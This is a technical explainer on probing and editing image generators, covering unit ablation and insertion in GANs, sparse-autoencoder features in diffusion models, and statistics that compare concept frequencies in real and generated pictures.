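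Insertion tests whether a scene allows an object, while ablation can test whether the scene requires it. In a generator trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues zeroed 20 units for each of five object classes and measured the effect over 1,000 pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. In bedrooms, however, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms.

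Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional the generator has learned to treat an object as being. A room without chairs would hardly count as a conference room, and modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows. If they are right, resistance to ablation is a sign of a strong relation between the object and the scene.

But an object could also survive because more than 20 units draw it. The living-room generator has 65 units in one layer that match sofas, and the dining-room generator has 31 that match tables or parts of tables. In the 2020 study, a kitchen generator often drew large windows while its best window unit was inactive. Ablating all the matching units would help distinguish between the two explanations. So would comparing two objects with the same number of matching units, one essential to the scene and one optional.

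In *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) used the same units to edit real photographs. They reported a case in which zeroing the chair units left distorted pieces resembling chair legs. A scene that required chairs should keep usable ones, so these fragments suggest that the ablation missed some units.

Ablating units in a classifier shows which objects the network uses to recognise a scene. Bau and colleagues identified the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts and found that they responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing those four units lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed. The experiment doesn't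 test how the network treats an object in the wrong scene.

Ablating units can also repair some faulty pictures. People searched generators related to the church generator for units that were active where pictures had visible defects, and found 20 in about ten minutes.

Zeroing those units lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. This works when particular units cause the fault. If a generator puts grass inside a room, the grass units may be working correctly, and zeroing them would also remove the grass outside the window.

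### Turning the door test into a diagnosis

The door experiment becomes a test for concepts learned without context if the average causal effect is split by background, meaning whatever the segmenter finds at the position before the intervention:

effect on background b = E[s(units on) | b] − E[s(units off) | b]

Plotting this effect for each background gives an insertion profile. The profile should be high on every background if the network learned the object without context, but high only where the object belongs and near zero elsewhere if the object is tied to particular scenes. A profile near zero on every background means only that the units don't draw the object.

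The following table gives invented numbers for door units, grass units in a generator that has learned where grass grows, and grass units in one that hasn't.

| Background | Door units | Grass units, relation learned | Grass units, relation missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building wall | 40% | 3% | 33% |
| Bare ground | 5% | 48% | 36% |
| Tree | 2% | 5% | 34% |
| Sky | 1% | 1% | 29% |

Each profile's score is the base-2 logarithm of the effect on the fitting background divided by the average effect on the other three. For doors, the effect is 40% on walls, the fitting background, and averages about 2.7% on the others, so the score is log₂(40/2.7), or about 3.9. Grass scores log₂(48/3) = 4.0 if the generator has learned the relation and log₂(36/32), or about 0.2, if it hasn't. Dividing every effect by the object's usual frequency, as Bau and colleagues do, leaves these scores unchanged.

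The test should skip positions that already contain the object. On an existing lawn, insertion adds nothing but ablation removes grass, so the difference between the two is large even if the units can't create new grass. Counting only newly drawn pixels, as the 2020 study did for doors, avoids this problem.

The backgrounds also have to match the relation being tested. A wall, a tree and the sky differ at the position itself, so a generator can tell them apart without using the rest of the scene. An indoor lawn is a harder case, because the floor of a room and a patch of bare ground may look alike up close. Testing that case requires a generator trained on both indoor and outdoor scenes, rather than only churches or only living rooms, with separate scores for floors and open ground.

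### The grass unit

The church generator has a unit for grass, which Bau and colleagues identify as unit 14 on their project page. A demonstration shows a user removing grass from the ground in front of a building. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* changes the look of existing grass to match a reference picture. In Bau's thesis, door units produce no door when switched on over grass.

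Neither these works nor *GAN Dissection* nor the 2020 study of individual units measures what happens when the grass units are forced on against different backgrounds. The steep profile for doors was therefore measured, but the flat profile for grass is a prediction about what a faulty generator would do. These results don't support the claim that the church generator learned grass without context.

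### How a profile can mislead

A generator with a flat profile may still place objects correctly in normal use. Forcing grass units on in the middle of the sky creates a combination of values that the earlier layers may never produce. The generator could place grass correctly in its early layers and lack only the later suppression that doors receive. Its ordinary pictures would then be fine, and the missing suppression would matter mainly to people using editing tools that switch units on directly. A flat profile therefore needs a second check, such as comparing how often grass appears in the wrong places in ordinary generated pictures and in real ones.

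A steep profile can be wrong in the other direction. When a generator misplaces grass on its own, its early layers may set all 512 units to values typical of grass, so that no unit at that spot conflicts with the others. Forcing on only 20 units is a weaker intervention, and the surrounding evidence might override it. The search could add to this problem because it selects units using positions where insertion is already known to work, so it rarely tests whether units can draw a door on an unusual background.

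Poorly chosen units can also make it look as if an object depends on the scene. In the student project *Analysis of GANs*, Gurnani and Wu picked the units most often active on chairs and windows, without testing their causal effect, and tried to insert each object in ten pictures per setting. Windows appeared in six conference rooms but only two churches. Parts of chairs appeared in three dining rooms, and no chairs appeared in restaurants, where chairs belong. The samples are tiny, but the restaurant result shows why failing to insert an object is weak evidence about the scene until the same units have inserted that object somewhere else.

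Varying the strength of the inserted values would also improve the diagnosis. The photograph editor multiplies these values by an adjustable factor. An experimenter could raise the factor gradually and record the level at which the object first appears on each background. If grass requires a much higher factor on a wall than on the ground, the generator has learned some of the relation between object and background, even if a very high factor produces grass on both.

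Finally, the segmenter has to recognise objects in places where they rarely or never appeared in its training data. Bau and colleagues found that it gave spurious labels such as "sky" and "building" to distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator. They reduced the problem by leaving out units associated with unrealistic pictures. Even on ordinary photographs, its average IoU for objects was only 23.4%. If the segmenter relies on context, it may miss a well-drawn door in the sky, and the profile will look steeper than it is. People should therefore check a sample of the insertions, particularly those where the segmenter detects no change.

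### Rewriting a scene relation

If a generator contains a rule about where objects go, it should be possible to find the rule and change it. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) traces the next step in this research to the door that couldn't be added to the sky. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treated a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the list of unit values at one position entering the layer, and might stand for "top of a tower". The value v is the small pattern that the layer produces in response, such as a pointed roof. With the layer's weights arranged as a matrix W, the memory is

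v ≈ W · k

To link a chosen key k\* to a new value v\*, such as a treetop, while disturbing the other links as little as possible, they add one term to the weights:

new W = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The matrix C records how the units vary together over all keys. In a linear layer, Λ is the required change in output, v\* − Wk\*, divided by the number k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. The output for any other key k changes by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues find Λ by optimisation, but they still restrict the change to this single direction.

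In a newer church generator, StyleGAN2, the method changed 92.0% of dome pixels as intended when replacing domes with spires. It changed 48.7% when replacing domes with trees, although the training photographs contained no trees growing out of buildings. Retraining all the weights on the same examples changed only 41.2% and 10.2% as intended, with much larger side effects elsewhere in the picture.

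Another experiment changed a relation between distant objects. In a kitchen generator, adding windows to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of pictures that differed only in their windows to change one direction in layer 6. After the edit, adding windows dimmed the reflections instead. The evidence is a set of example pictures with no error rate, but it suggests that a relation between objects in a scene can be concentrated in a small part of a network.

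In the same paper, Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of a layer's values without their neighbours, and found that the network usually drew the same object as in the full picture. In Progressive GANs this held from about layer 4 onwards, the layer changed in the door experiments. If neighbours matter so little by then, the 492 unchanged units at the same position are a more likely reason than the neighbours for the door's failure to appear in the sky. The treetops on towers fit this explanation, because that edit copies the complete pattern for a tree instead of forcing on 20 units, although it was done in a different generator.

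Overwriting all 512 units at a sky position would test the explanation. The search for causal units did this when it selected its training positions, but *GAN Dissection* doesn't report how often a door appeared in the sky. If doors often appeared, the later layers would contain no real check on where doors belong, and the steep profile would mostly reflect a conflict between door units and sky units.

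Watermarks are separate evidence that 20 or 30 units may not capture a whole concept. The StyleGAN2 generator sometimes copied watermark text from its training photographs. In 1,000 generated pictures, Bau and colleagues counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 best-matching units left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 and began to distort the buildings. An edit along one direction of the weights removed all the watermarks. The direction mixes many units, so it can isolate a concept that no small set of units matches exactly.

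*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the technique to recognition, changing how a classifier responds to a concept. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the same technique to correct unreliable classifiers. The meaning of "unit" has also broadened. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), it includes both directions that combine many channels and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few recognisable parts. Experimenters can force such features on and off in diffusion models in much the same way.

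## Adding learned features to diffusion models

Text-to-image diffusion models can generate both lawns and living rooms, so an experimenter can try to add grass to a room, which isn't possible with a generator trained only on churches. Single units are poorly suited to this because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) instead trained sparse autoencoders, whose features tend to represent one thing each. They also built an editor that lets a user paint a region and adds a feature there as the model generates the picture.

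### Learning the features

Surkov and colleagues worked with SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its network has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt. Each block computes an update for every position of the image grid, using the other positions and the prompt, and adds it to the existing values:

output at (i, j) = input at (i, j) + update at (i, j)

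Surkov and colleagues removed each block's updates in turn and kept the four blocks that mattered most to the picture. The network runs these in the order down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

They then recorded the updates while SDXL Turbo generated pictures for 1.5 million captions. The grid has 16 × 16 positions, which gives 384 million updates per block, each a list of 1,280 numbers. A separate autoencoder for each block learned to rewrite every update as a weighted sum:

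update ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s₅₁₂₀f₅₁₂₀

The feature vectors f are the same for all pictures and positions. The weights s vary by position, and the autoencoder sets all but the k largest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the weighted sum of features and the original update. With k = 10, the sums explain 74% of the variance in down.2.1 but only 59% in mid.0, so the features miss a good deal of what the blocks compute. The later experiments used k = 160.

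This procedure finds candidate features without a segmenter, but someone still has to work out what they represent. For down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to caption each feature based on the pictures in which it was most active. One caption reads "Indoor plants and greenery", which names a setting as well as an object. This is unsurprising, because each block combines information from the whole grid before computing an update. Adding such a feature may therefore also add some of the object's usual context.

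### Painting a feature into a picture

To insert a feature, the editor changes the block's update to

new update at (i, j) = update at (i, j) + α · M(i, j) · f

The mask M is 1 inside the painted region and 0 outside it, and α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the feature. Surkov and colleagues add the vector to the original update rather than to the autoencoder's approximation of it, so approximation errors don't affect the picture.

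Adding a feature leaves in place everything the block had already computed for that region. If someone adds a grass feature to a floor, the later blocks receive both floor and grass features, much as the sky values remained when Bau and colleagues switched on door units in the sky. The experimenter should therefore try several strengths, as with units.

The way SDXL applies a prompt can also make a feature look suppressed. At each step, SDXL runs its network once with the prompt and once without, then amplifies the difference between the results. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both runs, the effects counteracted each other and no stripes appeared, even at double strength. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best. Without this correction, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the scene had suppressed the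 stripes.

### One feature with the others off

In an ordinary picture, an added feature competes with the prompt and with all the other active features. The empty-prompt test removes most of this competition. Surkov and colleagues gave the model a blank prompt and replaced one block's entire update, at every position, with a single feature:

output at (i, j) = input at (i, j) + γ · k · μ · f

Here μ is the feature's average weight when it is active, k compensates for the other features that would normally be active, and γ adjusts the strength.

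Features from down.2.1 often produced things related to their captions. Surkov and colleagues measured this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches text. The captions scored 0.19 on average with the empty-prompt pictures, 0.21 with pictures that strongly activated the feature, and 0.12 with random pictures. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the empty-prompt pictures, so the scores are good evidence that these features cause what their captions describe.

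The other blocks gave different results. Features from up.0.1 produced texture-like pictures, which matched the word "texture" slightly better than photographs of real textures did. Features from up.0.0 produced abstract pictures with no apparent connection to the pictures that activate those features. A concept without its surroundings can therefore appear as a subject, a surface or nothing recognisable, depending on the block.

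If adding a grass feature in down.2.1 produces a meadow with a horizon, the feature includes some context. A feature that produces only blades of grass may represent just the look of grass. But this test can't show whether the model would keep grass out of a living room, because the picture contains no room.

Even with an empty prompt, the other ten blocks still produce a picture. With the random seed in this study, the unmodified picture looked like a painting of nature with a lot of green and brown. This makes it a poor baseline for testing a grass feature, since some greenery would be there anyway. Comparing each result with the unmodified picture, over several seeds, would reduce the problem.

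### Composition, detail and style

Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds local details and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. Removing down.2.1's updates changed the size and orientation of objects and the framing of the picture. The role of mid.0 is less clear. Some of its features are active at the left border of the main object, on necks or at the lower right of faces, and Surkov and colleagues think some may represent how objects relate to each other.

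They also measured how far a feature's effect spreads. The table shows the average change in pixels where the feature was active and where it was inactive, after they added five times its existing activation. The largest possible change is 765.

| Block | Apparent role | Change where active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 101.4 | 78.7 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 33.2 | 15.2 |
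| up.0.0 | Local detail | 63.6 | 23.3 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture, style | 68.6 | 21.9 |

The original caption gives the two columns of numbers in the opposite order, but the accompanying discussion only makes sense with the order used here.

For down.2.1, the change outside the active region is 78% as large as the change inside it, compared with 32% for up.0.1. Adding grass to a living room through down.2.1 might therefore turn the room into a garden, where the grass belongs. Adding it through up.0.1 would leave more of the room intact but might only give the carpet a grassy texture.

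The effects of up.0.0 features depend most clearly on the surrounding image. Surkov and colleagues found these features good for editing details "as long as the context is relevant", and think they often need suitable features in earlier and later blocks to have an effect. For example, they painted an ear feature onto the ears of a pirate and a cat. Painting it onto a wall would test how much its effect depends on a head being there.

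SDXL Turbo doesn't explicitly encode where each position lies in the grid, but linear classifiers predicted the location from the inputs to the four blocks with 95.6% to 99.4% accuracy. So if the model draws grass on a ceiling, the cause is probably not missing information about position.

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) found a similar division in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Features in the middle of the network grouped photographs of pets by the animal's position relative to the background, while features in a later layer grouped photographs by textures such as grass. If the look of grass and the arrangement of a scene are largely separate inside the network, a model could plausibly learn one better than the other. But Kim and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions before training the autoencoders, so their features don't indicate where the grass was. The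 grouping also doesn't show that the texture features cause the model to generate grass.

### From SDXL Turbo to larger models

The features came from one-step generation, but they also worked with four steps and in the full SDXL model over 25 steps, without retraining. The autoencoders still explained much of the variance, and the set of active features changed little after the first few steps.

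FLUX has a different architecture, so Surkov and colleagues had to train a new autoencoder, with 12,288 features, on layer 18 of its fast version, FLUX-schnell. Adding a feature at that layer and every later one worked well, and the same features also worked in the slower FLUX-dev. The evidence for FLUX is a set of example pictures. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) extends the training to several layers and denoising steps of FLUX.1.

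In models with many steps, the experimenter can also choose when to start adding a feature. In SDXL, starting later preserved more of the original picture. Adding grass from the first step lets the model generate a garden around it, but grass added after a room has formed is more likely to conflict with the room. Results from different starting points are therefore not directly comparable.

### What RIEBench measures

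Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure whether features cause the intended changes. Each example uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny" and "a cute little pig". SDXL Turbo generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmenter outlines the two animals. The method calculates each feature's share of the total activation inside each outline. It then regenerates the bunny picture while adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

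The CLIP score measures how well the new picture matches the pig prompt, and LPIPS, a learned metric, measures how different it looks from the original. A good edit matches the prompt well with little change to the picture. The benchmark has 296 examples in nine categories, including adding an object, deleting one and changing the background. Autoencoder features outperformed both single neurons and transfers of whole updates in every category except deletion, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

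RIEBench measures whether an edit succeeds, but not whether the added object is in a plausible place. When the task is to add flowers to a woman's hair, the mask comes from a picture in which the model, given a prompt, has already drawn flowers there. The features are therefore added only where the model has put flowers before, and never on her chin or on the wall behind her. The scores might not penalise a bad position either, since a door floating above a lawn could match the prompt "a house with a door" quite well and change little of the original picture.

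The paired pictures may also affect which blocks seem important. The method selected features from up.0.0 most often for adding, deleting and changing objects, but seldom selected any from down.2.1. This surprised Surkov and colleagues because down.2.1 features have strong effects in the editor. The two pictures in a pair usually have similar compositions, so there may be little composition for those features to transfer.

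### A feature that activates on grass need not draw it

Choosing a grass feature the usual way, by looking for one that is active in pictures of grass, can pick the wrong feature. In a case study of one prompt, Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features of up.0.0. Changing six of them had the expected effect, but changing the other three, including one that activates on pavilions, did not.

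The strongest evidence for this gap comes from language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a model completing a sentence about which language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

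Guo and colleagues prove that activation data can't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. An intervention can push activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs, and the data then contain no information about how the output responds. Grass painted into a living room may be a case of this kind. The network's gradient, the slope of its output with respect to its activations, supplies the missing information:

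predicted effect = average over inputs of (change in activations · gradient of the output)

In four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder, this formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect of removing a feature 91–97% of the time. Linear probes, which are simple models fitted to the activation data, were correct only 17–35% of the time.

The same calculation could screen features in an image generator. If the output is a segmenter's score for grass in the painted region, a single backward pass through the segmenter and the generator gives the gradient at every position, and therefore a prediction of each feature's effect there. These predictions hold only for small changes. A door, for example, may appear suddenly once the strength passes some level, so promising cases still need to be tested with full insertions.

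Recognition models show a similar gap. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie et al., 2026) studied vision encoders, which turn pictures into activations for recognition. One feature was active on birds with pale tail feathers, but it could have represented the tail's colour or pose, or birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature's activation and used a separate decoder to turn the result back into a picture, the tail became whiter. Across the study, changing a feature in individual image patches moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so even the direction of an effect needs checking.

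*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves features in diffusion transformers by comparing a text description with the image patches that activate each feature. Features found by a contrastive version of this search strengthened the described content in the target region more than those found by direct matching, but they didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture better. Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for the added features separately in each case, so their results don't show how well a fixed strength would work.

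A feature's label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes language-model features that seemed to stand for an AI's disclaimers about itself. Strengthening them switched the text to a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. The paper also reports three features that were individually replaceable but jointly necessary. It recommends testing several strengths, testing sets of features as well as single ones, and using random directions for comparison.

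In diffusion models too, combinations of features can make edits that a single feature cannot. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how features influence each other and identifies context features, a suppressor and companion features that allow such edits. For example, companion features overcame the model's preference for a particular colour more often than the target feature alone did. This advantage also appeared in FLUX.1[dev], but SD3.5-medium showed only a tendency in the same direction. If grass fails to appear in a living room, the experimenter could therefore look for a feature that suppresses it, switch that feature off and try again.

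### Testing where a feature can go

To test placement, an experimenter would add one feature at many positions in many scenes. As in the tests with units, the experimenter first needs a feature that reliably produces the object where it belongs. The scenes should include settings where the object belongs and settings where it doesn't, and the prompts shouldn't mention the object.

The 16 × 16 grid divides into 16 squares of 4 × 4 positions. Painting the feature into each square of 100 scenes at four strengths gives 6,400 pictures, which is manageable with a model that needs at most four steps. For each picture, the experimenter records one of four outcomes:

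| Outcome | Door feature | Grass feature |
|---|---|---|
| Appears and fits | A door in a house wall | A lawn in a garden |
| Adapts | A wall forms around the door | The grass becomes a green rug |
| Suppressed | The sky is unchanged | The floor stays bare |
| Appears where it cannot belong | A door hangs in the sky | A lawn covers the living-room floor |

If the last outcome is common and adaptation and suppression are rare, the model has probably learned the object without context. In adaptation, either the object or the scene can change, and comparing the area outside the mask with the original picture helps to show which one did. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much change any disturbance would cause.

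The words "a living room" in the prompt may also suppress grass, even if the model would accept grass next to a sofa, because they influence every transformer block. Switching to an empty prompt once the room has formed would show how much of the suppression depends on the text.

In their closest experiment, Surkov and colleagues switched on 12 features in pictures from three unrelated prompts, such as one for a classroom. They switched on each feature at every position at once, so the results don't show where an object can be added.

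### Measuring consistency across contexts

A feature's effects in many scenes can be summarised with a measure that Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, developed for a language model. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. After scaling each list of changes to length one, giving vectors v₁ to vₙ, they calculated the average similarity between all pairs:

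C = (‖v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

C is 1 if the effect has the same direction in every context, and close to zero if the effects are unrelated.

Consistent effects were rare. Across three autoencoders, only 25 of 10,632 features linked to facts about cities had effects that shared a single direction, as did 3 of 239 features linked to tasks such as copying from the prompt. Many of the remaining features didn't fit any category, so they don't necessarily all behave erratically. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% of the city features had effects that mostly stayed within a few directions.

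For images, v could be the change in an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image's content. Suppose a door feature adds a door in five scenes with walls and slightly darkens the sky in five others, and the two changes are unrelated. The squared length of the sum is then 5² + 5² = 50, so C = (50 − 10)/90, or about 0.44. If the feature added a door in the same way in all ten scenes, C would be 1.

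The score of 1 is a warning sign here because the feature does the same thing in the sky as on a wall, though someone who wants a dependable editing tool would prefer that score. A low score is also ambiguous, since it can come from a learned scene relation or from a feature with erratic effects. Calculating C separately for each background distinguishes these cases. The door feature in the example scores 1 both on walls and in the sky, while an erratic feature would score low on both.

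## Comparing how often concepts occur in real and generated images

Painting a grass feature onto a floor shows how a generator responds to an intervention, but not how often it draws indoor grass on its own. To measure that, researchers can count what appears in a large set of ordinary generated pictures and compare the counts with those from real photographs. This requires only finished pictures, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. But most published comparisons count one concept at a time, so the counts for grass can match exactly even if the generator puts it in rooms where it rarely appears in real photographs.

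### Objects that GANs leave out

In an early comparison of this kind, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmenter, as in the tests with units, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs, and compared the average area that each class covered. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture.

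They summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

FSD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average area of each class in the generated and real pictures. The covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the areas of each pair of classes vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Among three bedroom generators, WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN scored 85.2 and StyleGAN scored 22.6. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, which is roughly what a perfect generator would score.

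A class of object can cover less area in generated images than in real ones because the generator never draws the object or because it draws it too badly for the segmenter to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues searched for values inside the network that would make its later layers reproduce a given photograph. The search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so if an object is missing from a reconstructed photograph, the generator probably can't draw it. For most of the missing objects, the generator drew the scene as if they had never been there. MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* includes an exception, in which a couple kissing on the steps of a church vanished but left the texture of a wedding dress on the door.

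Omitting an object is a different fault from misplacing it, since a generator that never produces fences can't misplace them. The covariances contain information about which objects appear together, but the FSD combines it with everything else it measures.

### One score for each of 32,000 concepts

The segmenter's fixed list of 336 classes misses anything that isn't on it, such as the white space on a document. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder to find the concepts instead. Their procedure has five steps:

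1. They sampled 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, a collection of web images that also supplied training data for the models under test.
2. Each of four text-to-image models generated a new picture from every caption.
3. DINOv2, a vision model that learns from pictures without labels, turned each real and generated picture into 261 feature vectors.
4. A sparse autoencoder rewrote these vectors as sums of a few concepts from a dictionary of 32,000.
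5. For each concept, they compared its average activation in the generated pictures with its average in the real ones.

Unlike the autoencoders in SDXL Turbo, which work inside the generator, this one works on finished images, so the same list of concepts applies to all four models. Bohacek and colleagues trained it on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, so concepts that are rare in ImageNet may be missing from the list.

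Both sets share the same captions, so an odd scene that a caption describes should appear in both, and the comparison won't count it as an error.

The score for concept k is

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal averages give 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scores above 0.9. Without further scaling, these cut-offs correspond to a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, in either direction.

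The paper also gives a second form, which it presents as equal to the first:

δ(k) = p(generated) / (p(real) + p(generated))

Here p is proportional to e raised to the negative sum of the concept's activations over a set of pictures. Substituting this gives σ(sum over real pictures − sum over generated pictures), where the argument has the opposite sign from the first form. Suppose a concept's average activation is 1 in real pictures and 3 in generated ones. The first form gives σ(2), or about 0.88. The second gives about 0.12 even if averages replace the sums, and practically zero with sums over 10,000 pictures.

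The mistake probably comes from treating activations as energies. In physics, a state with high energy is improbable, but a high activation means the concept is strongly present. The paper's examples and a proof in the appendix fit the first form, although another formula in the appendix reverses the order again. Anyone reimplementing the score should use the first form.

Even the first form is hard to interpret for rare concepts. Activations can't be negative, so a concept's average activation can't fall below zero. If bird feeders appear in 1% of photographs with an activation of 10, their average activation is 0.1. If a model never drew one, the concept would score σ(−0.1), about 0.48, which is close to neutral. The appendix mentions a normalisation step that may rescale the activations before this calculation. In any case, a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a concept has become ten times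 rarer.

### What the four models suppress and exaggerate

The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 (2022) and Kandinsky 2.1 and PixArt-α (2023). Because these models are old, the results are only weak evidence about current generators.

All four models suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them. The skewness of the scores, which is negative when the longer tail is on the low side, ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Captions could explain part of this. If the caption of a garden photograph doesn't mention the bird feeder, a model will probably leave it out of the generated picture. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions account for some of the largest differences between individual pictures.

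They therefore tested the bird feeder directly. ChatGPT-4o wrote 50 prompts that highlighted bird feeders, and the models generated five pictures from each. Kandinsky sometimes drew a holder or a string but generally no complete feeder. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for which the feeder had not been a suppressed concept, could draw it. Glossy DVD discs gave the reverse result. For these two concepts, a low score reflected an inability to draw the object. The study did not test other suppressed concepts this way, and they might reappear when a prompt names them. In related work, *RAIGen* searches for attributes that are rare in the training data but still present in a model's internal representations.

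The exaggerated concepts include wooden backgrounds, palm trees and shadows under animals. All four models drew these shadows too dark, often almost solid black. Bohacek and colleagues found no clear example of a concept that only one model exaggerated.

The concept "shadow under an animal" includes a scene relation, because it specifies where the shadow is. A single concept's score can therefore reveal a relational error if the dictionary has an entry for the combination. The dictionary is unlikely to have one for grass on a living-room floor, because an autoencoder learns its concepts from photographs and few photographs show this.

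The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated much less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). These figures should be closer together if the web images alone determined which concepts go missing. But picture size may have contributed to the difference, because Bohacek and colleagues generated everything at 512 × 512 pixels, while their PixArt checkpoint was made for 1,024 pixels.

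Errors were larger for concepts that are rare in real pictures. This matters for misplaced objects because a combination of concepts can't be more common than its rarer part, and is usually much less common. A small difference isn't always a good sign either, because some of the generated pictures whose concepts matched the originals most closely appeared to be copies of memorised templates.

### Why matching frequencies can hide an indoor lawn

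Suppose grass appears in 40% of real pictures and 40% of generated ones, with the same average activation. Its score is then σ(0) = 0.5, which is neutral. The table shows how 10,000 pictures of each kind could produce this result if half of them show interiors.

| Pictures | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, with grass | 10 | 200 |
| Indoors, no grass | 4,990 | 4,800 |
| Outdoors, with grass | 3,990 | 3,800 |
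| Outdoors, no grass | 1,010 | 1,200 |

Indoor grass has risen from 0.1% to 2% of all pictures, but fewer outdoor pictures contain grass, so the total number of pictures with grass stays at 4,000. The number of indoor pictures hasn't changed either. No statistic that treats grass and interiors separately can detect the problem, no matter how many pictures it uses.

The ratio of the joint frequencies does detect it:

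joint log-ratio = log₂ [ p(grass, indoors) in generated pictures / p(grass, indoors) in real pictures ]

In the example, this is log₂(0.02/0.001), or about 4.3. But a joint frequency can also rise because the generator draws more grass everywhere. If grass became one and a half times as common in every setting, the joint log-ratio would be 0.58 even though the relation hadn't changed. Subtracting the separate log-ratios for grass and for interiors removes this effect:

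relation shift = joint log-ratio − log-ratio for grass − log-ratio for interiors

This equals the PMI in the generated pictures minus the PMI in the real ones. In the table, the PMI rises from −7.6 in real pictures to −3.3 in generated ones, so generated pictures still show grass indoors less often than chance would predict, but the effect is far weaker than in photographs.

### Comparing pairs of attributes

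Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, showed the same blind spot with faces. They assembled three sets of 10,000 photographs, each with the same number of men, women and people wearing glasses. In sets A and B only men wore glasses, and in set C only women did.

CLIP scored each photograph for 20 attributes. Kim and colleagues then compared the distributions of these scores between sets using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence for single attributes was 1.52 between A and B and 1.51 between A and C, so it did not reveal the swap. For the pair "men and eyeglasses", the divergence rose from 5.68 to 251.34.

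The pair measure also revealed a fault in ProjectedGAN, which sometimes generated images of babies with beards. ProjectedGAN had the worst average pair divergence of eight face generators, although it had a better Fréchet inception distance than three of them.

A high pair divergence doesn't by itself prove that a relation is broken, because it also includes errors in the separate attributes. The definition of KL divergence allows an exact split:

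pair divergence = divergence of first attribute + divergence of second attribute + average relation shift

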